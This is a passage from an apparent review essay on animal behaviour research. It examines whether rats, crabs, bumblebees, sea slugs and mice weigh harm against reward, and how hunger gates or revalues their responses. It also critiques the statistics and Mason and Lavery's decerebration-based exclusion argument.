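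Whether hunger changes the slug's exchange rate is less certain. In the 2012 model, hunger, food signals and memories of earlier prey add up to the level of excitation in the network that controls feeding. Above a certain level, the slug turns towards a stimulus instead of away from it. Leaving memory aside, a simplified version is

E = H + aO − bB,

where H is the contribution of hunger, O the food signal and B the harmful signal, and the slug approaches when E exceeds a threshold. As in the worm model, the exchange rate is b/a, so a rise in H reduces the food signal that the slug needs without changing the exchange rate. However, the full model also has activity in the feeding network suppress the harmful signal. That would lower b as hunger rises, and the exchange rate would change after all.

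We cannot use the thresholds to distinguish between these versions, because a hundredfold rise is a multiplication on the scale of concentration but an addition of two steps on the tenfold scale that the researchers used. Offering the slug two sources of food would avoid this problem, which also arose with the guppies. One source could have a strong food signal mixed with an irritant, and the other a weak signal with no irritant. If hunger only adds the same amount to the attraction of both, the slug's preference stays the same on any scale. If hungry slugs choose the irritating source more often than fuller slugs do, hunger has changed the exchange rate between food and irritation.

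Very hungry slugs attack mildly harmful stimuli such as acidic seawater, even when these are not mixed with food. This doesn't look like weighing, because if hunger only reduced the weight on harm, the slugs would at most ignore the acid. Gillette and colleagues suggest that taking such risks may help a hungry predator catch prey.

Serotonin can produce a similar reversal. Hirayama and colleagues applied taurine, a deterrent chemical, to one side of the head in 20 slugs that were not very hungry, and 18 turned away. Twelve minutes after a serotonin injection, 3 turned away, 11 did not turn and 6 turned towards the taurine.

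The 2012 model explains this with a switch in the turning circuit. By default, the circuit turns the slug away from whatever touches it, but enough excitation in the feeding network redirects the signal so that the slug turns towards it. The location of the switch is still a hypothesis, but the effect also appears in nervous systems removed from the body. These cannot move, so researchers read the direction of the turn from motor nerve activity. Nervous systems from hungry slugs produced turns towards the stimulated side, while those from less hungry slugs produced turns away from it. Stimulating a single feeding command neuron could switch the direction from away to towards.

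Gillette and colleagues described their model of the slug's choices as "hedonically structured", and later work in this line of research also uses the language of affect. But the model needs only signals that add, inhibit and redirect one another. *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* turned these relations into a program called Cyberslug, which reproduces the slug's decisions under varying conditions. *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision* describes a later version in which the simulated animal turns towards a painful stimulus when it is very hungry and away from it when it is fuller.

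## Graded balancing in dose-response experiments

In a dose-response design, the experimenter varies the strength of a deterrent or reward in steps and measures how an animal's behaviour changes. If an animal weighs cold against sweetness, it should tolerate slightly more cold for a slightly sweeter drink. Researchers have looked for this pattern in rats, fish, crabs and bees, and have usually found that both the deterrent and the reward affect what the animals do, but showing that any individual animal shifts its choices by degrees is much harder.

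### Rats, cold and sweetness

In the 1980s and 1990s, Cabanac and his colleagues ran experiments in which rats had to endure cold to get food or drink. In an early experiment, the rats had to cross a cold tunnel to reach their food, and they responded by eating larger meals less often. This reduced the number of crossings, but a rat that simply waited until it was hungrier before setting out would do the same. In *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l’aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, Swiergiel and Cabanac (1988) tested whether rats still match their intake to the energy in their food when they have to endure cold to eat. They accustomed seven rats to feeding for two hours a day and required them to enter a −15 °C environment to get food.

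Balasko and Cabanac came closer to a full dose-response design in an experiment that Brown and Birch describe. Water-deprived rats crossed a tunnel to reach a drink sweetened with saccharin. Balasko and Cabanac varied the tunnel's temperature and the saccharin concentration, and the rats drank a little more with each increase in either. The researchers used the results to construct a trade-off surface, which predicts how much a rat will drink at combinations of temperature and sweetness that are new to it.

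The simplest surface of this kind would be a plane. If T is the temperature and c the concentration of saccharin, the amount drunk is

L = L₀ + pT + qc,

where p and q are positive. When the tunnel gets one degree colder, the rat drinks as much as before only if the concentration rises by p/q, so p/q is the exchange rate between warmth and sweetness. Lines of equal L on the surface are isoclines, like the curves for the courting guppies.

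A smooth surface rules out strict priority over the range tested. If avoiding cold always came first, sweetening the drink would not have made the rats drink more in a cold tunnel. Brown and Birch contrast this result with much older experiments on electric shock and eating, in which one factor stopped mattering once the other reached a certain level.

The surface is consistent with both fixed weights and reflex competition. A plane has the same exchange rate everywhere, so fixed weighting predicts a perfect fit. Under reflex competition, cold could suppress drinking through one pathway while sweetness promoted it through another, and the equation would have the same form as the simple model of the nematode at its barrier. Slime moulds, which have no neurons, also trade food against light.

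Cabanac took such results as evidence for his theory that pleasure is a common currency. He and his colleagues also relied on evidence that some kinds of brain stimulation never satisfy an animal, which suggests a signal for reward in general rather than for food or water. But in *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) proposed measuring pleasure by the choices animals make, so a smooth surface of choices cannot confirm that pleasure produced them. Human subjects can also rate how pleasant a stimulus is, which gives a second measure to compare with their choices.

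His group's approach spread to other vertebrates. Experiments with iguanas again set cold against attractive food. In goldfish, Millsopp and Laming set feeding against electric shock, and fish that had gone without food were less likely to respond to a shock in the feeding area, as Barr and Elwood (2024) note in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*. This shows that the response to shock varies with hunger, but plotting a dose-response curve requires testing several levels of shock or food.

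Whether a curve looks smooth also depends on what the experimenter measures. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* describes an experiment in which mice that had fasted overnight could reach liquid food only by standing on a grid that could be electrified. Without current, they quickly went to the food. A current of 0.12 milliamps limited their visits and their eating. A current almost six times as strong, 0.7 milliamps, had a similar effect on how much they ate, but their movements around the chamber were very different. An experimenter who recorded only food intake at these two currents could have concluded that mice respond to shock in an all-or-nothing way and lack the graded balancing found in a nematode.

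### Hermit crabs, shells and shocks

Elwood and his colleagues used the shells of hermit crabs as the competing good. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs small shocks of a single intensity inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left shells of a preferred species than of a less preferred one. Most shocked crabs stayed in their shells. When later offered a new shell, these crabs were more likely than unshocked crabs to approach and enter it. They also approached it sooner and inspected it for less time before moving in.

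The change in how crabs treated a new shell is hard to explain as a withdrawal reflex, because the shock had ended by then. But it provides little evidence about graded balancing, because a single shock intensity gives only one point on a dose-response curve. The companion experiment with rising voltages quantifies the difference between the shells, since crabs in shells of the preferred species tolerated about 2.7 V more on average before leaving.

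In his review of shelter experiments, Elwood reports that crustaceans respond more strongly both to higher voltages and to repeated shocks. In a rising series, a crab that leaves its shell at a higher voltage has also received more shocks, so its leaving point may reflect both intensity and repetition. The comparison between shells is still valid if both groups went through the same series, but the voltages don't necessarily show how strong a single shock would need to be to drive a crab out.

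In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) used the same kind of rising series of shocks but varied the smell of the water. The smell of a predator kept more crabs in their shells, but it had no effect on the voltage at which the others left. Brown and Birch write that crabs need a higher voltage to leave when they sense a predator's odour, but the experiment did not find this.

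The two measures can give different results because only the crabs that leave have a leaving voltage. Suppose ten crabs would leave at 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 19 V, and the series stops at 19 V. If the smell of a predator raises every crab's leaving point by 5 V, only five crabs leave, at 15 to 19 V. Their average is 17 V, compared with 14.5 V for all ten crabs without the smell. The average rises by 2.5 V, half the true amount, because it excludes the five crabs that would have left above 19 V, and an experiment could miss a rise that small.

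But if the smell makes half the crabs stay put at any voltage and doesn't affect the others, fewer crabs leave, and the average voltage at which they leave hardly changes. Magee and Elwood's results are closer to this pattern, which resembles gating more than a change in how much shock a crab will tolerate to stay safe.

A highly concentrated odour from an animal that does not prey on hermit crabs also made them less likely to leave their shells, so some of the crabs may have been reacting to strong smells in general rather than to the risk of meeting a predator outside.

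### The averaging problem

A group average can change smoothly even when no animal's behaviour does. Suppose ten animals receive shocks that rise one volt at a time, and each has a fixed voltage that triggers it to leave. The first leaves at 10 V, the second at 11 V, and so on up to 19 V, so 10% of the group has left by 10 V, 50% by 14 V and 100% by 19 V. A smooth curve would fit these percentages well, although no animal weighed the shock against another motive.

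A very different group could produce nearly the same curve. Suppose all ten animals are alike, but the voltage at which each one leaves varies from one occasion to the next. If the two sources of variation are independent, then

total variance = variance between animals + variance within each animal.

For leaving points from 10 to 19 V, the variance between animals is 8.25, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.9 V. Ten identical animals whose leaving points varied from moment to moment with the same standard deviation would leave over about the same range of voltages. One pass through the series cannot distinguish these animals from animals with fixed triggers. A second pass could, because each animal with a fixed trigger would leave at the same voltage as before.

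The better test of whether an animal weighs costs against benefits is whether its switching point moves when the competing good changes. A crab that leaves a poor shell at 12 V, a fair one at 14 V and a good one at 16 V shows graded balancing, even if each switch is abrupt. Repeating the series would not be enough, because an animal that compares costs and benefits without error also switches abruptly, at the point where the cost first exceeds the benefit, and a gradual change in how often it chooses an option may only reflect noise.

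In the hermit crab experiments, which provide part of this evidence, crabs in preferred shells left at a higher average voltage than crabs in less preferred shells. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least some crabs must have responded to the quality of the shell. But each crab had only one shell, so the average difference of 2.7 V does not show how many responded. It would be the same if every crab tolerated 2.7 V more in a better shell, or if a quarter of them tolerated almost 11 V more and the rest ignored shell quality.

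Barr and Elwood gave each animal many more trials, with 20 two-minute trials for each of 60 shore crabs. They placed the crabs, one at a time, in a lit area next to a dark shelter. The light was either dim (180 lux) or bright (2,060 lux), and a crab that entered the shelter received no shock, a 6 V shock or a 12 V shock, depending on its group. There were six groups of ten crabs.

In the first trial, 57 of the 60 crabs entered the shelter. Over the whole experiment, crabs entered more often when the light was bright and less often when the shock was strong. The level of shock made a marked difference in bright light, but in dim light crabs rarely entered at any shock level. This interaction was statistically significant over all 20 trials but not in the last five, when light and shock each still had an effect. In dim light, crabs that never received a shock also used the shelter less as the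 trials went on. Barr and Elwood suggest that these crabs may have been avoiding being picked up from the shelter, since the experimenter removed every crab at the end of each trial. If crabs in dim light had little reason to enter, a shock could not reduce their entries by much, and this alone might explain the interaction.

Twenty trials can show how consistently a crab behaves at one level of shock and light, but they cannot show how the same crab would behave at another. The crustacean and bee experiments all leave some part of the averaging problem unsolved:

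| Experiment | Levels of harm each animal met | Levels of the competing motive each animal met | When it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit crabs, fixed shock | one | one shell species | after a shock |
| Hermit crabs, rising shock | several, in rising order | one shell species | during the series of shocks |
| Hermit crabs, odour | several, in rising order | one odour condition | during the series of shocks |
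| Shore crabs | one voltage, or no shock | one light level | before the shock, from the second trial |
| Bumblebees | unheated, then 55 °C | one pair of sugar concentrations | mostly before contact, by learned cues |

A rising series at least exposes each animal to several levels of harm. Gieré, Thevenot and colleagues (2024), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, object that most animal tests of pain still depend on reflexes, and they built a test for rats that uses a rising series. The rat can move freely between a dark compartment, whose floor gets hotter, and a brightly lit one. Its record could therefore show whether it gives up the dark gradually or all at once. Tracing an exchange rate would also require repeating the test with the same rat at several brightnesses.

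### The bumblebee curve

The bumblebees' gradual shift between feeders appears in a comparison of four separate groups, each offered a different sugar concentration in the unheated feeder. Gibbons and colleagues tested 41 bees from eight colonies and analysed 32. Ten of those had equally sweet feeders, so the data on conflict between sugar and heat come from 22 bees at three concentrations.

The share of visits to the hot feeders could fall gradually across these groups as the cool feeders became sweeter, even if no bee balanced heat against sugar. Each bee could follow a rule such as "use the cool feeder if it holds at least 25% sugar, and otherwise go to the sweetest", with a minimum that differed from bee to bee. Brown and Birch describe something similar at intermediate differences in reward, where some bees chose the hot feeder and others chose the cooler, less sweet one. Because the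 experiment used only one harmful temperature, it cannot show whether a bee's minimum would change if the plate were less hot, as it should if the bee is weighing the heat.

The statistical analysis is disputed. In their critique, *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University used a signal detection model, in which an animal makes a noisy estimate of each option and picks the one that seems better. They point out that even a microbe could be hard-wired to make a simple trade-off. Stronger evidence would be an interaction, in which the effect of heat depends on how much sugar is available elsewhere. Their re-analysis of the data found no support for the original conclusions.

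In their 2026 reply, Gibbons and colleagues accept that an interaction is needed and maintain that the bees showed one. The two sides disagree mainly about how to treat individual differences. Read and Nityananda's simplified model assumes that heat affects every bee equally, whereas the original model allows the effect to vary between bees. Gibbons and colleagues estimate that the variance in bees' responses to heat was 7.02, compared with 0.013 for their initial preferences. Such models usually work in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing an option divided by the chance of not choosing it. On that scale, a variance of 7.02 means that if the average bee made 50% of its visits to the hot feeders, a bee one standard deviation below or above the average could make 7% or 93%, respectively.

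Gibbons and colleagues seem to be right to allow for such large differences between bees, because many visits by one bee are not independent evidence about bees in general. Their model also fits the data much better. It gives a P value of 0.033 for the interaction (misreported as 0.039 in their original paper), or 0.037 when they include all 41 bees. Both values are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 and come from a single experiment. In the simpler model, the interaction had the opposite sign and disappeared without one particular bee. Read and Nityananda (2026) have since rejected the revised analysis as well, in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*.

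They also disagree about the nine bees that Gibbons and colleagues excluded for showing no clear preference for sweeter feeders before the heating began. Read and Nityananda describe these as nearly a third of the bees, while Gibbons and colleagues put the figure at about 22%. Both can be right, because nine is 22% of all 41 bees and 29% of the 31 whose feeders differed in sweetness, and all the excluded bees came from those 31. Excluding them was reasonable, since a bee that has not learned which feeder is sweeter cannot trade sweetness against anything. However, the curve therefore describes only bees that clearly preferred sweeter feeders.

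Even a well-supported interaction between heat and sugar would not rule out fixed weights if bees sometimes choose at random. Suppose a bee chooses at random on 10% of its visits, and on the rest heat lowers the log-odds of choosing the hot feeder by 2, whatever the sugar. If the hot feeder's extra sugar raises those log-odds by 6, heating it reduces its share of visits from 95% to 93%. If the feeders are equally sweet, the share falls from 50% to 16%.

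When we convert these shares back into log-odds, heat appears to have lowered them by 0.25 in the first case and 1.68 in the second. A model that ignored the guesses would produce an interaction in the same direction as the one Gibbons and colleagues report, even though the bee's exchange rate never changed. Bees may well sample a worse feeder now and then, so we would need to estimate how often they do this before treating an interaction as evidence of flexible weights.

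### Choosing before the harm

Reflex competition can most easily explain a choice that an animal makes during contact with a harmful stimulus. Rats in the cold tunnel felt the cold while they travelled and tasted the drink while they decided how much to take. Hermit crabs in the rising series could not taste or smell the quality of their shells the way a nematode smells diacetyl, but they had just received a shock when they left them.

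From the second trial onwards, the shore crabs decided whether to enter the shelter before receiving that trial's shock. Among those that entered, crabs that had received stronger shocks in earlier trials took longer, so the shocks affected the decision through memory. Running after a shock usually took the crab deeper into the shelter and did not depend on the brightness outside, and Barr and Elwood regard it as a probable reflex. Only crabs that received 12 V came back out of the shelter after a shock: 6 of 20 did, compared with none of the 20 that received 6 V.

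The clearest case of a choice made in advance comes from the bumblebee memory test, in which the feeders were unheated and held only water. The test used only two of the four sugar pairings, 10% against 40% and 40% against 40%, so it could not show a graded curve. Ten bees may also have been too few to reveal any change from their earlier choices. If they were divided equally, each pairing had five, and with five animals the standard rank test for paired data cannot give a P value below 0.0625, even if all five change in the same direction.

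Timing could also help identify how an animal makes its choice. Brown and Birch suggest that remembered pain may draw less attention than present pain. If so, a bee might require more sugar to put up with heat it is feeling than with heat it only remembers, giving the two situations different exchange rates. Brown and Birch do not treat this difference as a general sign of sentience, since people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid the dread of less pain later.

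### Replication and sample size

Brown and Birch acknowledge that nobody has directly repeated some of these experiments, and they advise against putting much weight on any single finding. The evidence from hermit crabs is somewhat broader, because Elwood's group found an effect of shell species at both fixed and rising intensities, and other laboratories have reported similar trade-offs. These experiments support the general claim that what a crab would lose affects its response to shock, though they do not confirm the exact voltages or the finding that odour affects whether crabs leave but not when.

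Rose (2014) reviewed studies claiming that fish feel pain and concluded that researchers had often misinterpreted their results, which often could not be replicated. He found comparable problems in research on invertebrates. He and his coauthors also point to fish that feed and behave normally soon after surgery. Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, replies that similar methods have produced remarkably similar results in fish and crustaceans, and that the responses of both go beyond reflexes. This answers the objection that these animals respond only by reflex better than it answers the objection about replication, since similar results in different species do not show that any one result would recur if the experiment were repeated.

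The need for replication depends partly on what the evidence will be used for. Birch has proposed that one well-conducted study with results consistent with pain should be enough to justify precautions for a group of animals. In *Assessing negative and positive evidence for animal pain*, Elwood (2017) responds by asking how to weigh such a study against negative results, using examples from his own work. A single positive result may justify sparing crabs from electric shocks without showing what kind of rule the crabs follow.

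Ethical limits also keep the samples small. Barr and Elwood deliberately used few crabs per group and kept the shocks as weak as they could. Testing each animal at several levels of harm and reward would solve the averaging problem with fewer animals, but each would endure more shocks or heat.

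## Sensitivity to internal state and the part of the brain that produces it

An experimenter can also keep the heat and the sugar constant and change the animal's internal state, usually by withholding food. Hunger alters how goldfish, nematodes and sea slugs respond to harm or food. It could do this through gating, which turns a reflex or a sensory signal up or down. It could also do it through revaluation, which changes what an outcome is worth to the animal and therefore the value of every action the animal knows will lead to that outcome.

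Gating changes the response to a stimulus that is acting on the animal now. In the simplest case, the response is

r = g × s,

where s is the strength of the stimulus and g depends on the animal's state. If the experimenter removes the stimulus, s is zero and hunger has nothing left to change.

Revaluation applies to outcomes that are absent. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

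where P(o | a) is the chance that the action produces outcome o, u(o) is what that outcome is worth to the animal in its present state, and the sum covers all the outcomes. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever produces a food pellet half the time and that pulling a chain produces sugar water half the time. If a pellet is worth 10 and a sip of sugar water 8, the lever is worth 5 and the chain 4, so the rat prefers the lever. If the worth of a pellet falls to 2, the lever is worth only 1, and the rat should switch to the chain before it has tried either action again. A rat that had stored only the numbers 5 and 4, without remembering which food each action produced, would go on pressing the lever until it had experienced the worse results.

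To test for revaluation, an experimenter changes the value of one outcome, withholds that outcome, and checks whether the animal immediately changes only the actions that used to produce it.

### Rats that ignore heat while they eat

Foo and Mason (2005), in *Sensory suppression during feeding*, found a strong case of gating in rats. They heated one hind paw through a wire mesh floor. The heat was harmless, but a rat would normally pull its paw away within seconds. A rat that was eating did so much later or not at all. UChicago Medicine's *Brainstem blocks pain to protect key behaviors* (2005) reports that the delay was six to eight seconds and that the rats had not been deprived of food, so eating itself must have caused the delay. The rats also ignored the heat as readily for ordinary chow as for chocolate chips, whereas a rat weighing pain against food should have tolerated more heat for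 food it liked more.

The delay depends on two groups of neurons in the ventromedial medulla, a small region low in the brainstem. ON cells strengthen pain signals and OFF cells suppress them. While a rat held and chewed food, its ON cells became less active and its OFF cells more active, as they do under morphine. When Foo and Mason inactivated the region with drugs, the delay disappeared. Howard Fields, who had discovered the two types of cell, described the result as a step towards understanding how the brain decides between feeding and fleeing. But as in the feeding leech, the pain signal may fade before anything compares it with the meal.

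This gate appears to be more selective than the leech's. A strong puff of air, which might suggest a predator, activated the ON cells and restored the response to heat when it came just before the meal. UChicago Medicine's *Comfort food* describes later experiments in which rats given bitter quinine reacted to heat as quickly as when they were not eating. After a drug made the rats ill, chocolate no longer delayed their response, but water still did.

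In 2011 Foo and Mason ran a strong salt solution into rats' mouths. Rats normally dislike this solution unless they are short of sodium, and Foo and Mason found that it suppressed reactions to heat only in rats that they had depleted of sodium. The animal's state changes how good the salt tastes, and the taste then determines whether the reaction to heat is suppressed. This resembles revaluation, since the same solution goes from bad to good. But the salt is in the rat's mouth throughout, so the rat doesn't need to remember or expect it.

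Similar gates exist in animals with much smaller nervous systems. *Descending GABAergic pathway links brain sugar-sensing to peripheral nociceptive gating in Drosophila* describes one in fruit flies, where detecting sugar in the brain leads to the suppression of nociceptive signals in the periphery. In nematodes, hunger alone can weaken the avoidance of heat, even with no food present. In *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons*, worms received four-second pulses of heat that warmed the surface beneath them by 2 to 8 °C. Fed worms reliably backed away. After an hour without food, worms responded less to the weaker pulses but about as much as before to the stronger ones. After six hours, they backed away from even the strongest pulses little more often than worms do spontaneously. Adding the smell of food made no difference, so the worms were responding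 to a lack of nutrients, not a missing odour.

### Hunger and lasting pain in mice

Hunger and eating suppress different kinds of pain. In *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain*, Alhadeff, Su and colleagues (2018) found that hunger weakened mice's responses to inflammatory pain, which lasts, but not their immediate responses to a harmful stimulus. A hungry mouse still pulls away from something hot, but an inflamed paw bothers it less. This makes sense because a quick withdrawal does a starving animal little harm, while resting an injury could keep it from finding food.

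Alhadeff and colleagues located the effect of hunger in the parabrachial nucleus, a part of the hindbrain that receives pain signals. If hunger had instead weakened the signal at the nociceptors, both kinds of response should have shrunk. Hypothalamic neurons that are active during hunger extend to the parabrachial nucleus and release a chemical called neuropeptide Y there. Activating this connection blocked the response to inflammatory pain as effectively as hunger or a painkiller.

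The same laboratory later identified the cells that receive this signal. Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *A parabrachial hub for need-state control of enduring pain*, found that parabrachial neurons with a receptor for neuropeptide Y became more active after an injury and their activity predicted how the animals coped with it. Hunger, thirst and signs of a predator reduced lasting pain by inhibiting these neurons, whatever the type of injury. Penn Today reports that the neurons kept firing steadily during lasting pain, and that Goldstein compares the mechanism to an "override switch".

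The experiments do not show that the nucleus puts different needs on a common scale, though it is a natural candidate because hunger, thirst, fear and pain all converge there. Hunger, thirst and fear all reduce the pain signal, so none of them has to be compared with another for pain to subside. To show that the nucleus contributes to a common scale, researchers would have to find that its activity also predicts how a mouse chooses between food and water, or how much food it will give up to relieve its pain.

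Pain can also suppress feeding through this nucleus. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* identifies parabrachial neurons that respond to harmful stimuli and send signals to the lateral hypothalamus. When the researchers activated these neurons, mice ate less often and worked less hard for food. Working for food comes closer to testing revaluation than eating does, because the food is absent while the mouse works. But a mouse that feels ill might put less effort into everything, so the experiment would also need a second action that leads to something other than food.

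### Devaluation and incentive learning

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson met this requirement in 1981 with a test now called outcome devaluation. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one type of food and received a second type for free. The researchers then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats refused that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food.

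Neither illness alone nor a gated response to food can explain the difference, because both groups had been equally ill and there was no food in the test. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined that memory with what they had since learned about it. Psychologists call an action that passes this test goal-directed.

With repetition, a goal-directed action can become a habit. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned about 100 rewards pressed the lever less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned about 500 did not, because their pressing no longer depended on the food's value. In trade-off experiments with long training, an animal that has made the same choice hundreds of times may therefore fail a revaluation test that it would have passed earlier.

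A rat has to learn what a food is worth in a particular state, such as hunger, before that state can affect its goal-directed actions towards the food. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson called this process incentive learning. In 1992 Balleine taught well-fed rats to press a lever for food and then tested them hungry, without providing any food. They pressed no more than rats that were still well fed, unless they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the food while full. Balleine and Dickinson later proposed that felt pleasure supplies the food's new value.

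Incentive learning complicates any test of whether hunger changes an exchange rate. Suppose bees learn about hot and cool feeders while well fed, and the experimenter then makes them hungry and offers unheated feeders that contain only water, as in the bumblebee memory test. If the hungry bees shift towards the colour that used to mark hot feeders with strong sugar, gating cannot explain the shift. If they do not, they might still be able to weigh heat against sugar, because they may never have tasted strong sugar while that hungry.

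### The cue for salt

Robinson and Berridge published an experiment in 2013 in which rats did not need this experience. A lever slid into the cage together with a sound, and then a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea ran into the rat's mouth through a tube. The rats soon learned to turn away from this lever and retreat. A different lever and sound came before sugar, and the rats approached and nibbled that lever.

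The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium, a condition these rats had never experienced. At the next test, the salt lever appeared but no salt followed. The rats went straight to the lever, which they had always avoided, and nibbled it almost as eagerly as the sugar lever. They had never tasted the salt solution in a state that would have made it pleasant, so the lever could not have become attractive through a new reward.

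This result shows more than gating of a taste, because the rats had nothing to taste. They must have remembered that the lever signaled salt specifically, since a memory that it signaled "something bad" would have kept them away. The result also casts doubt on the idea that animals must always relearn a cue's value when their needs change.

A fairly simple mechanism could still produce this result. Training could make the lever activate some of the same neurons as the taste of salt. If sodium depletion switches the output of those neurons from avoidance to approach, the rat will approach the lever for the same reason that it will swallow the salt. On this account, revaluation is gating applied to a memory instead of a sensation. It therefore requires a memory, which a reflex circuit that responds only to what is touching the animal does not have.

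The rats also did not need to choose an action for its consequences. The salt had always arrived regardless of what they did, so nibbling the lever could not obtain it. Rats in devaluation experiments have to connect an action with its outcome. That may explain why the response to the lever changed at once, while behaviour in the devaluation experiments changed only after incentive learning. The devaluation result is better evidence about weighing options, even though the salt result is more dramatic.

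### What a rat can do without a forebrain

Some sensitivity to internal state survives the loss of most of the brain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) reviews experiments on decerebrate mammals and birds. In a decerebrate rodent, the surgeon has removed or disconnected the cerebral cortex, the grey matter beneath it, the hippocampus, the olfactory bulbs and the diencephalon, which contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. The cut sometimes also removes the superior colliculi, two structures on the roof of the midbrain that help animals orient towards things, but it leaves the hindbrain.

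Decerebrate rats do not look for food, so Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren ran liquids into their mouths and recorded whether they swallowed them. Rats that had gone without food took more sucrose than rats that had just been fed. Hunger can therefore affect how much a rat swallows without the forebrain, as we would expect of a gated reflex.

Decerebrate animals' responses to injury can look emotional. Clifford Woolf's decerebrate rats cried out, turned to the injured place, licked or bit it, and tried to escape or attack. But as soon as the harmful stimulus stopped, they went back to sitting or grooming. Intact rats stay still or keep licking the injury afterwards, and they avoid the experimenter. Woolf saw none of these reactions in the decerebrate rats.

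Decerebrate rats can also learn. A normal rat placed head-down on a slope turns to face uphill. If turning brings a shock to the tail, both normal and decerebrate rats learn to stay put. Mason and Lavery distinguish this kind of learning, in which an inborn response changes its form or timing, from learning an arbitrary new action such as pressing a lever. Even spinal rats, whose spinal cord is disconnected from the brain, are capable of the first kind. They learn to hold up a hind leg for longer to avoid shocks, and after learning with one leg they learn faster with the other.

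Researchers have reported three failures that seem to have something in common:

- Salt appetite: Grill, Jay Schulkin and Francis Flynn reported in 1986 that decerebrate rats did not take more salt solution when they were short of sodium.
- Taste aversion: Grill and Norgren found that decerebrate rats went on swallowing a liquid that had repeatedly been followed by illness.
- Escape to a platform: Mason and Lavery cite a 1989 experiment in which decerebrate rats in a tank of water could not learn to climb onto a platform. Decorticate rats, which had lost the cortex but kept the thalamus and other structures, could.

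The division between what the hindbrain and the forebrain do does not fully match the division between present and absent stimuli. Escape to a platform and taste aversion fit it, because the first requires an animal to act towards a place it has not yet reached, and the second requires it to change its response to a taste because of an illness that came later. The failure of salt appetite does not fit, because the salt was already in the rats' mouths. Decerebrate animals can also learn that a sound predicts a shock, even when there is a gap between the two.

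The salt case is also puzzling because decerebration leaves in place the part of the hindbrain that, in mice, contains neurons that drive this appetite. *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* reports that stimulating these neurons made mice with no need of sodium drink a normally aversive salt solution and even consume rock salt. Silencing them made sodium-depleted mice take less. If rats have the same neurons, decerebration must disrupt the appetite without destroying them, perhaps by removing forebrain signals that activate them or forebrain areas that they act through.

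Decerebration would probably also affect the two pain gates differently. The ventromedial medulla is below the cut, so a decerebrate rat might still ignore heat on its paw while swallowing sucrose. The parabrachial nucleus, where hunger reduces lasting pain, is also below the cut, but the hypothalamic neurons that signal hunger to it are above the cut. Decerebration should therefore stop hunger from reducing lasting pain by this route.

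### Mason and Lavery's exclusion argument

Mason and Lavery use these findings to rule out behaviour that others have offered as evidence of sentience. They assume that consciousness in mammals and birds requires the cerebrum. If so, decerebrate mammals and birds are not sentient, and anything they can do must be possible without sentience. A sceptic who sees a fish do the same thing therefore has no reason to conclude that the fish feels anything.

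They apply the same reasoning to plants, single-celled organisms, spinal cords without brains, and people who are unaware of a stimulus, and call the whole group "S.P.U.D. subjects". They write that a fish could show every response found in the group and still "be no more sentient than a potato". They explicitly include changes in how a fish responds to harm when it has been deprived of food. If they are right, hunger's effect on how often goldfish react to a shock is not evidence of pain.

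Showing that a behaviour can occur without sentience establishes only that its probability without sentience is above zero. The behaviour can still be evidence of sentience. Suppose 90% of sentient species would respond less to harm when hungry, and 30% of non-sentient species would too. Observing this behaviour in a species would then triple the odds that it is sentient. Mason and Lavery's stronger claim is that responses equally likely with or without sentience are useless as evidence, however many a researcher collects. That is correct, but the claim that a particular response is equally likely in both cases needs its own support.

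Any animal that needs food benefits from taking more risks to get it when hungry, and circuits as small as the nematode's can produce this behaviour. Simple gating by hunger is therefore probably almost as common among animals without feelings as among animals with them, which puts the ratio between the two frequencies close to one.

None of the decerebrate findings shows revaluation, in which an animal changes an action because the value of an absent outcome has changed. Grill and Norgren's hungry decerebrate rats swallowed more of a liquid, but they faced no conflict because drinking it carried no harm. Their behaviour shows that an internal state can alter one response, but not that a decerebrate rat can make a trade-off. Treating both revaluation and the decerebrate findings as "sensitivity to hunger" will therefore exclude too much.

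The effects of painkillers show the same danger. Mason and Lavery note that morphine weakens the tail-withdrawal reflex in decerebrate and spinal rats, and conclude that a painkiller's effect on behaviour cannot distinguish pain from nociception. But one of the two papers they cite for this, by Brian Matthies and Keith Franklin, also reports that decerebrate rats respond to formalin, a long-lasting irritant. Morphine does not reduce that response, so the finding about reflexes does not necessarily extend to lasting pain.

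The argument also works in only one direction. A behaviour that decerebrate animals can't produce need not require sentience, because removing the forebrain takes away memory, spontaneous movement and much else. For example, decerebrate rats reportedly cannot learn taste aversions, yet Mason and Lavery cite an experiment in which rats acquired them under anaesthesia. This suggests that learning a taste aversion may require parts of the forebrain but not consciousness at the time.

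Mason and Lavery are cautious about this. They regard the learning of arbitrary actions as a promising indicator, and goal-directed actions that respond to devaluation as a still more specific one, but they point out that few people have tried to teach such actions to decerebrate animals. These animals rarely move spontaneously, so experimenters have little behaviour to reward. In one study, decerebrate duck embryos learned to flex their feet to avoid shocks to their wings, but this may have been only a modified reflex.

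### Where the cuts fall

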